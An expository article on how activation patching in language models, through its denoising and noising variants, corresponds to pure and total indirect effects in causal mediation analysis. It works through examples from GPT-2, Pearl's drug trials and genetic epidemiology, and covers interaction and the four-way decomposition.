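# Measuring how much of a model's behavior flows through an internal pathway

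## Patching experiments and the quantities they measure

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behavior. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, one that produces the behavior and one that does not, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measures how much of the behavior appears or disappears. Researchers often report the result as a percentage, saying for example that a component "recovers 40%" of the behavior. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations trained networks perform.

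In statistics, such a percentage is called a mediated share, the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug treats a disease but also gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect therefore runs through the aspirin, and one can ask how much. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked the same question about language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with a component of the network as the mediator. Epidemiologists have been asking it about people since the early 1990s, and the share has proved much harder to define than it looks.

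### Transformers and the residual stream

The language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

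An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer applies several attention heads in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then bringing a weighted mixture of their contents to the current position. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits. Much of the research on patching uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI published in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which makes it tiny by present standards, but researchers have mapped it more thoroughly than almost any other model.

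Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If x is the stream on entering a layer of GPT-2 small, the stream after that layer's attention heads is

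z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and after the MLP it is z + MLP(z).

The plain x in that sum makes the mediated share of a transformer component hard to measure. The output of one head, h₁, is added to the outputs of the eleven other heads and to x, which already contains everything that earlier layers have put there. Information about the input can therefore reach the later layers without going through h₁. The same holds for an MLP, whose output is added to a stream z that continues past it. All such routes around a component make up its bypass. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this architecture gives every component a bypass. (A mediator without one would have to be the entire stream at some depth, at every position.) The later layers receive only the sum, in which the component's contribution and the bypass are already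 mixed.

### The indirect object task

Patching requires a behavior that can be measured with a single number. The most common test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, which can be found by choosing the name that appears only once.

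The outcome, Y, is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The probability of the correct name alone, which averages 49%, is less informative because it also depends on things besides the task, such as whether the model predicts a name at all. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component can easily contribute a fixed amount to the logit difference, because each component adds its output to the stream and the logit difference is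 close to a linear function of the final stream.

The sentence about John and Mary is the clean input. The experiment also needs a corrupted input, a matched sentence that does not call for the answer "Mary". *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's essay on a faster approximation to the method, changes one token to swap the names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John". An ABC prompt instead uses three different names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to". No name occurs twice, so the rule no longer gives an answer. For their ABC prompts, Wang and colleagues replace all the original names with three unrelated random ones.

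The choice of prompt affects both the scale and the reach of the experiment. Swapping the names changes the outcome from a positive value to roughly its negative. Using an ABC prompt changes it to about zero, because nothing in the sentence favors Mary over John. This holds only on average, because GPT-2 small favors "John", the more common token. Nanda found a fixed bias in the model that raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to that of "Mary", a third of the total difference in his example. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged removes this bias.

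Patching can detect only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. The clean sentence and the name-swapped one both contain a repeated name, so a component that registers only that some name is repeated does the same thing in both, and copying its activity across has no effect. Patching from an ABC prompt, which has no repeated name, detects that component. Patching from either prompt misses components that register that the text is in English, because all three prompts are in English.

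### Four runs and two answers

Here a is the clean input, a' is the corrupted input, and M is the mediator, such as a single attention head. M(a) is the mediator's activity when the model runs on the clean input. The experiment uses up to four runs, or forward passes, of the same model.

The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and records the head's output at every position, M(a), and the outcome, Y(a). The researcher then does the same with the corrupted prompt to get M(a') and Y(a'). The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each saved vector has a counterpart at the same position in the other run.

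The remaining two runs mix clean and corrupted values. For Y(a', M(a)), the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved clean one, and lets the computation continue. Earlier components and the other heads in the same layer keep their corrupted values, while later components receive a stream that is corrupted except for the head's clean contribution. For Y(a, M(a')), the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces only the head's output with its corrupted value, so only the bypass carries clean information.

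Putting clean activity into a corrupted run is called denoising. Putting corrupted activity into a clean run is called noising.

An invented example with round numbers will do for most of what follows. Suppose the four runs give these logit differences:

| Run | Prompt | Mediator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a') | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |
| Y(a', M(a)), denoising | corrupted | clean | 1 |
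| Y(a, M(a')), noising | clean | corrupted | 2 |
| Y(a) | clean | clean | 4 |

The total effect of changing the input from corrupted to clean is Y(a) − Y(a') = 4. To express a patched outcome as a share of that total, researchers commonly use a normalized score, the recovery score:

recovery score = (patched outcome − corrupted outcome) / (clean outcome − corrupted outcome).

The score is 0 when the patch leaves the outcome at its corrupted value and 1 when the patch fully restores the clean value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compare different ways of running these experiments and write that the score "typically" lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not restrict it to that range, and a head that pushes the output away from the right answer can have a negative score.

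Denoising the mediator in the example raises the outcome from 0 to 1, which gives a recovery score of 1/4. A researcher who ran this experiment would report that the mediator carries 25% of the effect.

Noising the same mediator lowers the outcome from 4 to 2. Half the effect has gone, and a researcher who ran this experiment would report 50%. (The recovery score of the noised run is also 50%, but that is the half that survives without the mediator. The two halves are equal only because of the numbers chosen.)

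So one component has two shares, and the larger is twice the smaller. Both experiments use the same prompts, mediator and outcome, and sampling error cannot explain the gap because all four numbers in the table are exact. Medical researchers have to estimate effects from groups of different people, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Vig and colleagues note that language models avoid this difficulty, since one can compute a model's output on the same sentence under any intervention.

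Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activity is sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other. This advice is sound, but it does not establish whether either 25% or 50% is the share of the effect that flows through the mediator.

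Usage also varies between papers. Zhang and Nanda define activation patching as denoising. Three years later, Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the default way to measure a component's importance. A percentage reported without its method may therefore come from noising or denoising.

### History and names

Researchers were already switching individual neurons on and off in 2017 and 2018, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024). The survey credits Vig and colleagues (2020) with popularizing causal experiments on network components.

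Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In their worked example, the model followed "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and "he" at 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. They measured the ratio of "he" to "she", which rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. To find where in the network this effect arose, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set chosen neurons to the values they would have taken with "man". They did the same with attention heads, using longer sentences with pronouns, and found that ten heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. They also measured the effect that bypassed the mediator and found that the two effects added up to roughly the total, which surprised them because the system is so nonlinear. In the invented example, the mediator alone yields 1 and the bypass alone yields 2, which add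 up to less than the total of 4.

Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Instead of using a second sentence, they added random noise to the embedding of the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value, which is denoising. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Among the states at the subject's last token, restoring the one in layer 15 had the largest effect, recovering 8.7 of those points. They set aside the effect that bypasses the mediator as "noisy and uninformative".

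Wang and colleagues published their study of the indirect object task later in 2022, and they patched in the opposite direction. They started from the clean sentence, replaced activity along selected routes with activity from the ABC prompt, and looked for drops in the logit difference. Using these patches and several other kinds of test, they arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads, a subset of the model's components that they proposed as the mechanism of the behavior. The circuit is still a standard benchmark for methods that try to locate behaviors inside a model.

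The vocabulary of mediation has since come into common use. The journal version of the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it examines, from single neurons to whole layers. It also allows for replacement values that don't come from a second prompt, such as an average over many inputs or zero.

Researchers also refer to activation patching as causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing, representation denoising or resample ablation, but these terms are not always synonyms. "Resample ablation" usually means noising. "Causal tracing" can mean either denoising in general or only Meng and colleagues' procedure with random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term.

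## Natural direct and indirect effects

The 25% and the 50% in the invented example are shares of two different effects. Denoising the mediator measures its pure indirect effect, and noising it measures its total indirect effect. Epidemiologists have used both terms since 1992, but an older approach to mediation, still the usual one in psychology, cannot distinguish the two effects.

The older approach fits two regression equations, one that predicts the mediator from the exposure and one that predicts the outcome from both. The indirect effect is the exposure's coefficient in the first equation multiplied by the mediator's coefficient in the second. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, object that an effect defined this way does not exist apart from the equations. The product also has a causal meaning only under strong conditions,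 including that the mediator has the same influence on the outcome at every level of the exposure. The invented example violates that condition, because the mediator adds 1 to the outcome in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. The alternative is to first define an effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same individual, and then ask whether it can be determined from any data.

### Definitions

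Let Y(a, m) be the outcome when the exposure is a and someone sets the mediator to a chosen value m. The controlled direct effect at m is

Y(a, m) − Y(a', m).

In Pearl's aspirin example, the controlled direct effect is the drug's effect on the disease when every patient takes the same prescribed dose of aspirin. This effect can vary with the aspirin dose. It has no indirect counterpart, because no choice of aspirin dose stops the drug from acting on the disease directly.

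Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not produce an indirect effect either. Miles (2022) shows this with a small algebraic example in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, which can be restated in terms of aspirin. Suppose that half of all patients take aspirin whether or not they get the drug, and that the drug cures exactly those patients. The total effect is a 1/2 increase in the cure rate. If nobody is allowed to take aspirin, the drug cures nobody, so the controlled direct effect is 0. The difference is 1/2, even though the drug does not change anyone's aspirin intake.

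Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, did not fix the mediator at one value for everybody. They let it take the value that it would have had for the same individual under one exposure or the other. This gives the two mixed outcomes of a patching experiment, Y(a, M(a')) and Y(a', M(a)), and with them four effects:

| Effect | Definition | Invented example |
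|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total indirect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Pure direct | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total direct | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |

An indirect effect is the effect of changing the mediator while the exposure is held fixed, and a direct effect is the reverse. The effect is pure if the fixed variable has its unexposed value, and total if it has its exposed value. A "total indirect effect" is therefore different in kind from the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a'). For a population, each outcome in the table becomes an average over individuals.

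The total effect splits into a direct and an indirect part in two ways. Since Y(a) is the same as Y(a, M(a)), it is enough to add and subtract one of the mixed outcomes:

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] = total indirect + pure direct

Y(a) − Y(a') = [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] + [Y(a) − Y(a', M(a))] = pure indirect + total direct

In the invented example, these are 4 = 2 + 2 and 4 = 1 + 3. The two pure effects add up to only 3. The remaining 1 is the mediated interaction, the part of the effect that requires both the mediator and the bypass.

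The interaction between the direct and indirect pathways can account for the entire effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug alone does nothing, so the pure direct effect is zero. Aspirin alone also does nothing, so the pure indirect effect is zero too. Together they cure the patient, so the total direct and total indirect effects each equal the whole cure.

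### The two natural indirect effects

Pearl renamed the pure effects "natural" because the mediator keeps the value it takes naturally instead of one an experimenter sets. Pearl's natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect, and adding it to the natural direct effect does not generally give the total effect.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and many others use "natural direct effect" as Pearl does, but call the total indirect effect the "natural indirect effect". Their two natural effects always add up to the total effect. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, objects that this makes the sum true by definition, but the two effects no longer describe the same change. The direct effect starts from an unexposed person and introduces the exposure, while the indirect effect starts from an exposed person and removes the mediator's response.

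VanderWeele's usage has largely become standard in medical statistics, and Miles follows it as the common one. It has even been attributed to Pearl. The manual for *mediate*, a command in the widely used statistics package Stata, lists "natural indirect effect" under "Pearl's labeling of effects". But StataCorp's 2024 slides define that effect as the total indirect effect and list the effect Pearl meant separately, as the "pure natural indirect effect".

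Interpretability papers use both meanings. Vig and colleagues measured Pearl's natural indirect effect in their study of gender bias, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's convention, which corresponds to noising. NIE can therefore refer to a denoising result in one paper and a noising result in another.

### A drug and an enzyme

Pearl (2011) works through an invented clinical trial in which a drug stimulates an enzyme and the enzyme may help patients recover. The enzyme is present in 75% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. The recovery rates are:

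| | Enzyme present | Enzyme absent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 40% |
| No drug | 30% | 20% |

The controlled direct effect of the drug is 20 percentage points when the enzyme is absent and 50 when it is present. For the other effects one needs the mixed outcomes, such as the recovery rate of treated patients who have the enzyme levels they would have had without treatment. No patient in the trial is in that condition. Pearl's mediation formula fills the gap by combining two groups:

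average of Y(a, M(a')) = Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a').

Here A is the exposure a patient actually received, E[Y | A = a, M = m] is the recovery rate among patients with exposure a and enzyme status m, and the sum runs over the values of m. The recovery rates come from the treated patients and the enzyme frequencies from the untreated ones. The same recipe with the exposures exchanged gives the other mixed outcome:

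- No drug: 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.24
- Drug: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70
- Drug, with untreated enzyme levels: 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.56
- No drug, with treated enzyme levels: 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.275

The total effect is 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. The pure indirect effect is 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035, or 7.6% of the total effect, and the total indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, or 30.4%. The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect and total direct effects (0.035 + 0.425), and also of the total indirect and pure direct effects (0.14 + 0.32).

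Pearl concludes that the enzyme does more to help the drug work than to cure patients by itself. A substance that only stimulated the enzyme would achieve less than a tenth of the drug's effect. But if the drug no longer stimulated the enzyme, it would lose nearly a third of its benefit.

### What the formula assumes

These results hold only under several assumptions about what would have happened to patients in conditions they were never in. In the notation below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and C stands for characteristics measured before treatment, such as age. The independence only has to hold among patients with the same C.

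There must be no unmeasured confounding of exposure and outcome: Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with mild disease, those patients would recover more often anyway, and the drug would look better than it is. There must also be no unmeasured confounding of exposure and mediator: M(a) ⊥ A, given C. Those same patients might have more of the enzyme to begin with. Assigning the drug at random satisfies both conditions.

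Randomly assigning the drug does not remove confounding between the mediator and the outcome. The formula requires Y(a, m) ⊥ M among patients who received exposure a, given C. Suppose people in good general health produce more of the enzyme and also recover more easily. The gap between 80% and 40% among treated patients then partly reflects their health. Researchers could also assign the enzyme at random, but, as Miles points out, they could then no longer observe how the drug affects it. Pearl (2001) shows how to combine an experiment that randomizes both drug and enzyme with one that randomizes only the drug. This still requires an assumption about how the two sets of results are related within a single patient.

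Part of that assumption is that the exposure must not cause a confounder of mediator and outcome. Miles studied HIV patients in Nigeria to find out whether one drug regimen fails more often than another because patients take its pills less consistently. Some regimens may be more toxic, and toxicity can affect both pill-taking and the course of the infection. Measuring toxicity does not remove the problem. Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome for a patient who has the toxicity of regimen a but takes pills as if they had the toxicity of regimen a'. Both toxicity levels belong to the same patient, who only ever experiences one of them. Researchers can test for such a confounder, but no trial design can rule it out.

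The full requirement is cross-world independence: Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') for every m, given C. In the trial, a patient's enzyme status without the drug must not help predict how that patient would fare with the drug at any given enzyme status. The assumption therefore relates two worlds, one in which the patient gets the drug and one in which the same patient does not. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that checking it would take a crossover trial without carryover effects. Researchers would observe a patient with the drug, return the patient and everything else to the original state, and observe the patient again without it. Real patients can't be returned to their original state because they remember, age and recover. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that no physical experiment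 can ensure the assumption. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) still relies on it and describes it as untestable.

The cross-world assumption can fail even when the exposure causes no confounders, though many analysts treat ruling those out as enough. Andrews and Didelez give a counterexample in which knee surgery improves quality of life partly by improving walking speed. They imagine a gene that damages knees and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without surgery, the gene slows walking but causes no scars. After surgery, it causes scars, which lower quality of life, but it no longer affects walking because the joint is artificial. Walking speed and quality of life are therefore unconfounded in both groups. Yet a person's walking speed without surgery helps predict how well that person would do after surgery, so the assumption fails, and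 the failure can't be detected from the data. In one of their simulations, the true pure direct effect was −0.055 and the mediation formula gave −0.017.

They also reproduce a formula for the range of pure direct effects that are possible when one drops only the cross-world assumption. For the enzyme trial, this range is −0.04 to 0.56, which includes Pearl's 0.32. The total indirect effect could then be between −0.10 and 0.50, or −22% to 109% of the total effect. Even an infinitely large trial would not narrow this range. Other assumptions can replace cross-world independence. One is that the drug's direct effect on each patient is the same at every enzyme level, but the controlled direct effects rule that out here because they differ (20 and 50 points).

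### Effects of interventions nobody can carry out

Some statisticians conclude that natural effects are not proper scientific quantities. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, show that the pure direct effect does not correspond to any randomized experiment on the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. Anyone who accepts the slogan "no causation without manipulation" would therefore hold that no experiment could refute a claim about the effect.

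Pearl replies that some decisions involve switching off a causal route without fixing any variable. If a manufacturer can remove the headaches that a drug causes, it will want to know whether the drug would still work if patients took aspirin as they ordinarily do, which is a question about the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson accept such cases, but point out that they require an extra element, a way of altering the exposure so that it acts along only one route. Where such a modified drug is plausible, an experiment can test the effect. In other cases, the required intervention can be, in their words, "quite a stretch".

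Interventional effects avoid the difficulty by changing which value the mediator takes. Each patient's mediator is set to a value drawn at random from those of similar patients under the other exposure, instead of the value that patient would have had under it. An experimenter could in principle carry out this draw, and the definition needs no cross-world assumption. It also allows for confounders that the exposure causes, although the direct and indirect effects may then not add up to the total effect. Epidemiologists use interventional effects for complicated problems such as the one in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, which examines preeclampsia and infant death with four mediators, including preterm birth.

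Miles argues that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even without mediation. For example, a population might have two equal halves. In the first half, the exposure switches the mediator on, but the mediator does not affect the outcome. In the second, the mediator determines the outcome, but the exposure does not affect the mediator. The exposure therefore changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. But the interventional effect assigns mediator values by random draw, so people in the second half can receive values from the first. Switching from unexposed to exposed draws raises everyone's chance of an active mediator by 1/2. This affects the outcome only in the second half, so the interventional indirect effect is 1/4. Miles constructs cases that satisfy a standard causal model and come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

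VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and called them extremely unusual, because they require the two groups not to overlap at all. Miles replies that ruling them out is itself an assumption, and an insufficient one, because the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even if some people do have a mediated effect. The interventional effect is still a valid prediction of what would happen if someone reassigned the mediator at random, which is often what a health planner needs. But it fails Miles's criteria as a measure of how much of an effect passes through the mediator, and I see no good reply to that for studies of mechanism.

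### The same premises for a neural network

A neural network meets the requirements of Andrews and Didelez's crossover trial because a forward pass doesn't change the weights, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. Patching also produces the mixed outcomes, which no crossover trial on people could do.

The exposure is unconfounded because the researcher chooses the prompt. The mediator and outcome would be severely confounded if the researcher only observed the network, because earlier layers feed both an attention head and the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching removes the earlier layers' influence on the head's output by setting that output directly.

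Those earlier layers are also confounders that the exposure causes, as toxicity may be in the HIV study. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream guarantees such confounders for every component, and take this as a reason to suspect that patching does not isolate a component's effect. These confounders are an obstacle in human studies because researchers cannot observe a patient's toxicity under both regimens. With a network, researchers can record the earlier layers in both states and compute the mixed outcomes directly. The paper proves that denoising gives exactly the pure indirect effect and noising exactly the total indirect effect, so the only remaining concern is that these two effects differ.

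The cross-world assumption is also unnecessary, because the noised run gives Y(a, M(a')) directly. Miles notes that an individual's indirect effect can never be determined from data on people. In a network, we can measure the effect for each pair of prompts and then average if we want to. The intervention described by the mixed outcomes is also possible, because the patched run carries it out.

Interventional effects therefore lose their main advantage, but a researcher can still measure one by accident. If the replacement activity comes from other prompts chosen at random instead of the matched one, the average effect can be nonzero even when no matched pair shows a mediated effect, as in Miles's divided population. A researcher can also measure the controlled direct effect at zero by setting a head's output to zero in both the clean and the corrupted run. Subtracting that from the total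 effect leaves a difference that combines mediation with interaction, as in the aspirin example.

Pearl (2011) ties the choice of which effect to report to the decision at hand. The total indirect effect is the amount that would be lost if the route through the mediator were blocked, and the pure indirect effect is the amount that would remain if only that route worked. A researcher who plans to disable a head on clean prompts needs the total indirect effect, which is 2 out of 4 in the invented example. A researcher who wants to know what the head's clean activity can achieve by itself needs the pure indirect effect, which is 1 out of 4. The phrase "the share that flows through the head" fits both effects, and even with full access to the model, further runs cannot determine which one to report.

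## Interaction between a pathway and the rest of the system

Denoising and noising disagree in the invented example because the mediator adds 1 to the logit difference when the bypass is corrupted and 2 when it is clean. Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 2 − 1 = 1.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, give the standard formula for two exposures that are each present or absent: p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. Here p₁₁ is the risk with both exposures, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the risks with only one of them, and p₀₀ is the risk with neither. The result is zero when the two effects simply add up. With the mediator and its bypass as the two causes, the formula becomes

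mediated interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

In the example, the mediated interaction is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1. The terms can be grouped to give either the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect or the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect. The formula uses only the four runs described earlier, so anyone who has both denoised and noised a component can calculate its mediated interaction without running the model again.

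In 2013, VanderWeele used this quantity to divide the total effect into three parts:

Y(a) − Y(a') = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + mediated interaction.

In the invented example, the total effect of 4 is the sum of the mediator's pure effect (1), the direct effect (2) and the interaction (1). Denoising measures only the mediator's pure effect, which is 25% of the total. Noising also includes the interaction, which raises the mediator's share to 50%.

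The problem disappears if there is no interaction, because the pure and total versions of each effect are then equal and the total effect splits in only one way (*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, 2024). *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* gives a numerical example constructed so that no individual needs both causes at once. The total effect is 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives an indirect effect of 0.1853, and so does multiplying the exposure's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome (0.6036 × 0.3070).

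### AND gates and OR gates

A component and its bypass can interact because a transformer's later layers are nonlinear. If those layers were all linear, the component's output would have the same effect no matter what else was in the residual stream. Suppose that a simplified MLP neuron outputs max(0, x − 1), where x is its input, and that the component and the bypass each add 1 to x when they are clean. The neuron then acts as an AND gate, outputting 1 when both are clean and 0 when only one is.

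If the output instead rises with x but levels off at 1, the two routes act as an OR gate, where either is enough by itself and the second adds nothing.

| Mediator | Bypass | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |

In the AND gate, denoising the mediator leaves the outcome at 0, so its pure indirect effect is 0% of the total effect. Noising the mediator lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, so its total indirect effect is 100%. The mediated interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the entire effect.

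In the OR gate, the results are reversed. Denoising restores the whole behavior (100%), and noising has no effect (0%) because the bypass is still clean. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is negative because either route alone produces the behavior, so adding their separate effects counts the same outcome twice.

According to *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022), the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen used "synergism" for cases in which an effect needs both risk factors. Pearl's patient who needs both the drug and the aspirin is one such case. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) adds several others. One involves clownfish, which are all born male, and in each group one adult turns female. The group of males is the exposure, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Without the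 males there would be no female, but the female also needs a male to reproduce, so the whole effect is mediated interaction.

Ikram and VanderWeele compare reversible with irreversible damage, using two medical examples in which the exposure acts entirely through the damage. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect is therefore all mediated interaction, and the pure indirect effect is zero. Radiation can cause infertility by damaging the ovaries or testes. This damage persists after the radiation stops, so the pure indirect effect is 100% of the total effect. They add that a single risk factor might cause reversible damage at low doses and irreversible damage at high ones. Its pure indirect share would then rise with the dose, even though the route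 stayed the same.

### The four-way decomposition

In 2014, VanderWeele split the pure direct effect in two, giving four parts in all. This separates the effect an exposure has without the mediator from the effect that requires the mediator to be present but does not require the exposure to cause it.

The derivation is simplest for a mediator that is either present (1) or absent (0), such as the enzyme in Pearl's drug trial. A patient's outcome under exposure a is then Y(a, 0) + [Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0)] × M, because the bracket counts only if the mediator is present. Substituting this into the pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), gives

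[Y(a, 0) − Y(a', 0)] + I × M(a'),

where I = Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0) − Y(a', 1) + Y(a', 0) is the interaction between exposure and mediator. The first term is the controlled direct effect with the mediator absent. VanderWeele calls the second the reference interaction. The same substitution turns the mediated interaction into I × [M(a) − M(a')] and the pure indirect effect into [Y(a', 1) − Y(a', 0)] × [M(a) − M(a')].

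In the enzyme trial, I averages 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.30. The enzyme is present in 40% of untreated patients, and the drug raises this by 35 points. Under the assumptions of the mediation formula, the drug's total effect of 0.46 has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | The drug works without the enzyme | 0.20 (43%) |
| Reference interaction | The drug works better with the enzyme, which the patient would have had anyway | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 (26%) |
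| Mediated interaction | The drug works better with the enzyme, which the drug itself produced | 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 (23%) |
| Pure indirect effect | The enzyme produced by the drug helps without any further action of the drug | 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 (8%) |

The first two parts add up to the pure direct effect of 0.32, and the last two to the total indirect effect of 0.14.

The split between the first two parts depends on the reference value chosen for the mediator. If the reference is "enzyme present", the controlled direct effect is 0.50 and the reference interaction is −0.18. They still add up to 0.32, and the other two parts do not change. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a general formula for any fixed reference value m\*, and points out that the reference interaction is zero for an individual whose unexposed mediator value equals m\*. In a patching experiment,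 the corrupted activity M(a') is an obvious reference. Choosing it makes the reference interaction zero, which leaves three parts instead of four.

### Genes, smoking and lung cancer

VanderWeele applied the four-way decomposition to a dispute about certain genetic variants on chromosome 15. People who carry them smoke more and are also more likely to get lung cancer, and researchers disagreed about whether the variants act through smoking or directly. The data came from 1,836 lung cancer patients and 1,452 controls at Massachusetts General Hospital. VanderWeele compared people who had two copies of one variant with people who had none, using cigarettes per day as the mediator. Two copies multiplied the estimated risk by 1.77, an excess of 0.77 over no change:

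| Part | Excess risk | Share | 95% confidence interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect (no smoking) | 0.30 | 39% | −11% to 89% |
| Reference interaction | 0.42 | 55% | 8% to 101% |
| Mediated interaction | 0.034 | 4% | −3% to 11% |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.014 | 2% | −1% to 5% |

The variant seems to raise the risk mainly by making smoking more dangerous, and only slightly by making people smoke more. The reference interaction is the largest part of the effect and the only one whose interval excludes zero. Almost none of the effect is purely mediated, and including the mediated interaction raises the share only to 6%. An analysis with just two categories would therefore classify 94% of the effect as direct, and a reader could easily conclude that smoking has little to do with it.

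The 39% for nonsmokers is very uncertain. Large meta-analyses found no association between the variants and lung cancer in people who had never smoked, which suggests that the true figure is close to zero. The number of cigarettes also does not measure how deeply people inhale. If the variants affect inhalation depth, some of their effect through smoking appears in the table as interaction.

### Mediated, interactive and eliminated shares

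Researchers combine the four parts into three different proportions of the total effect.

VanderWeele defines the proportion mediated as the sum of the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction, divided by the total effect. It measures how much of the effect would disappear if the exposure no longer changed the mediator. If carriers of the variant smoked only as much as they would have without it, their excess risk would fall by about 6%.

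The proportion attributable to interaction is the reference interaction plus the mediated interaction, divided by the total effect. It measures how much of the effect depends on the exposure and the mediator occurring together, whatever caused the mediator. For the variant, it is 59%. This figure could help a clinic that cannot help every smoker quit, because a large positive interaction means that quitting prevents more cancer among carriers than among non-carriers.

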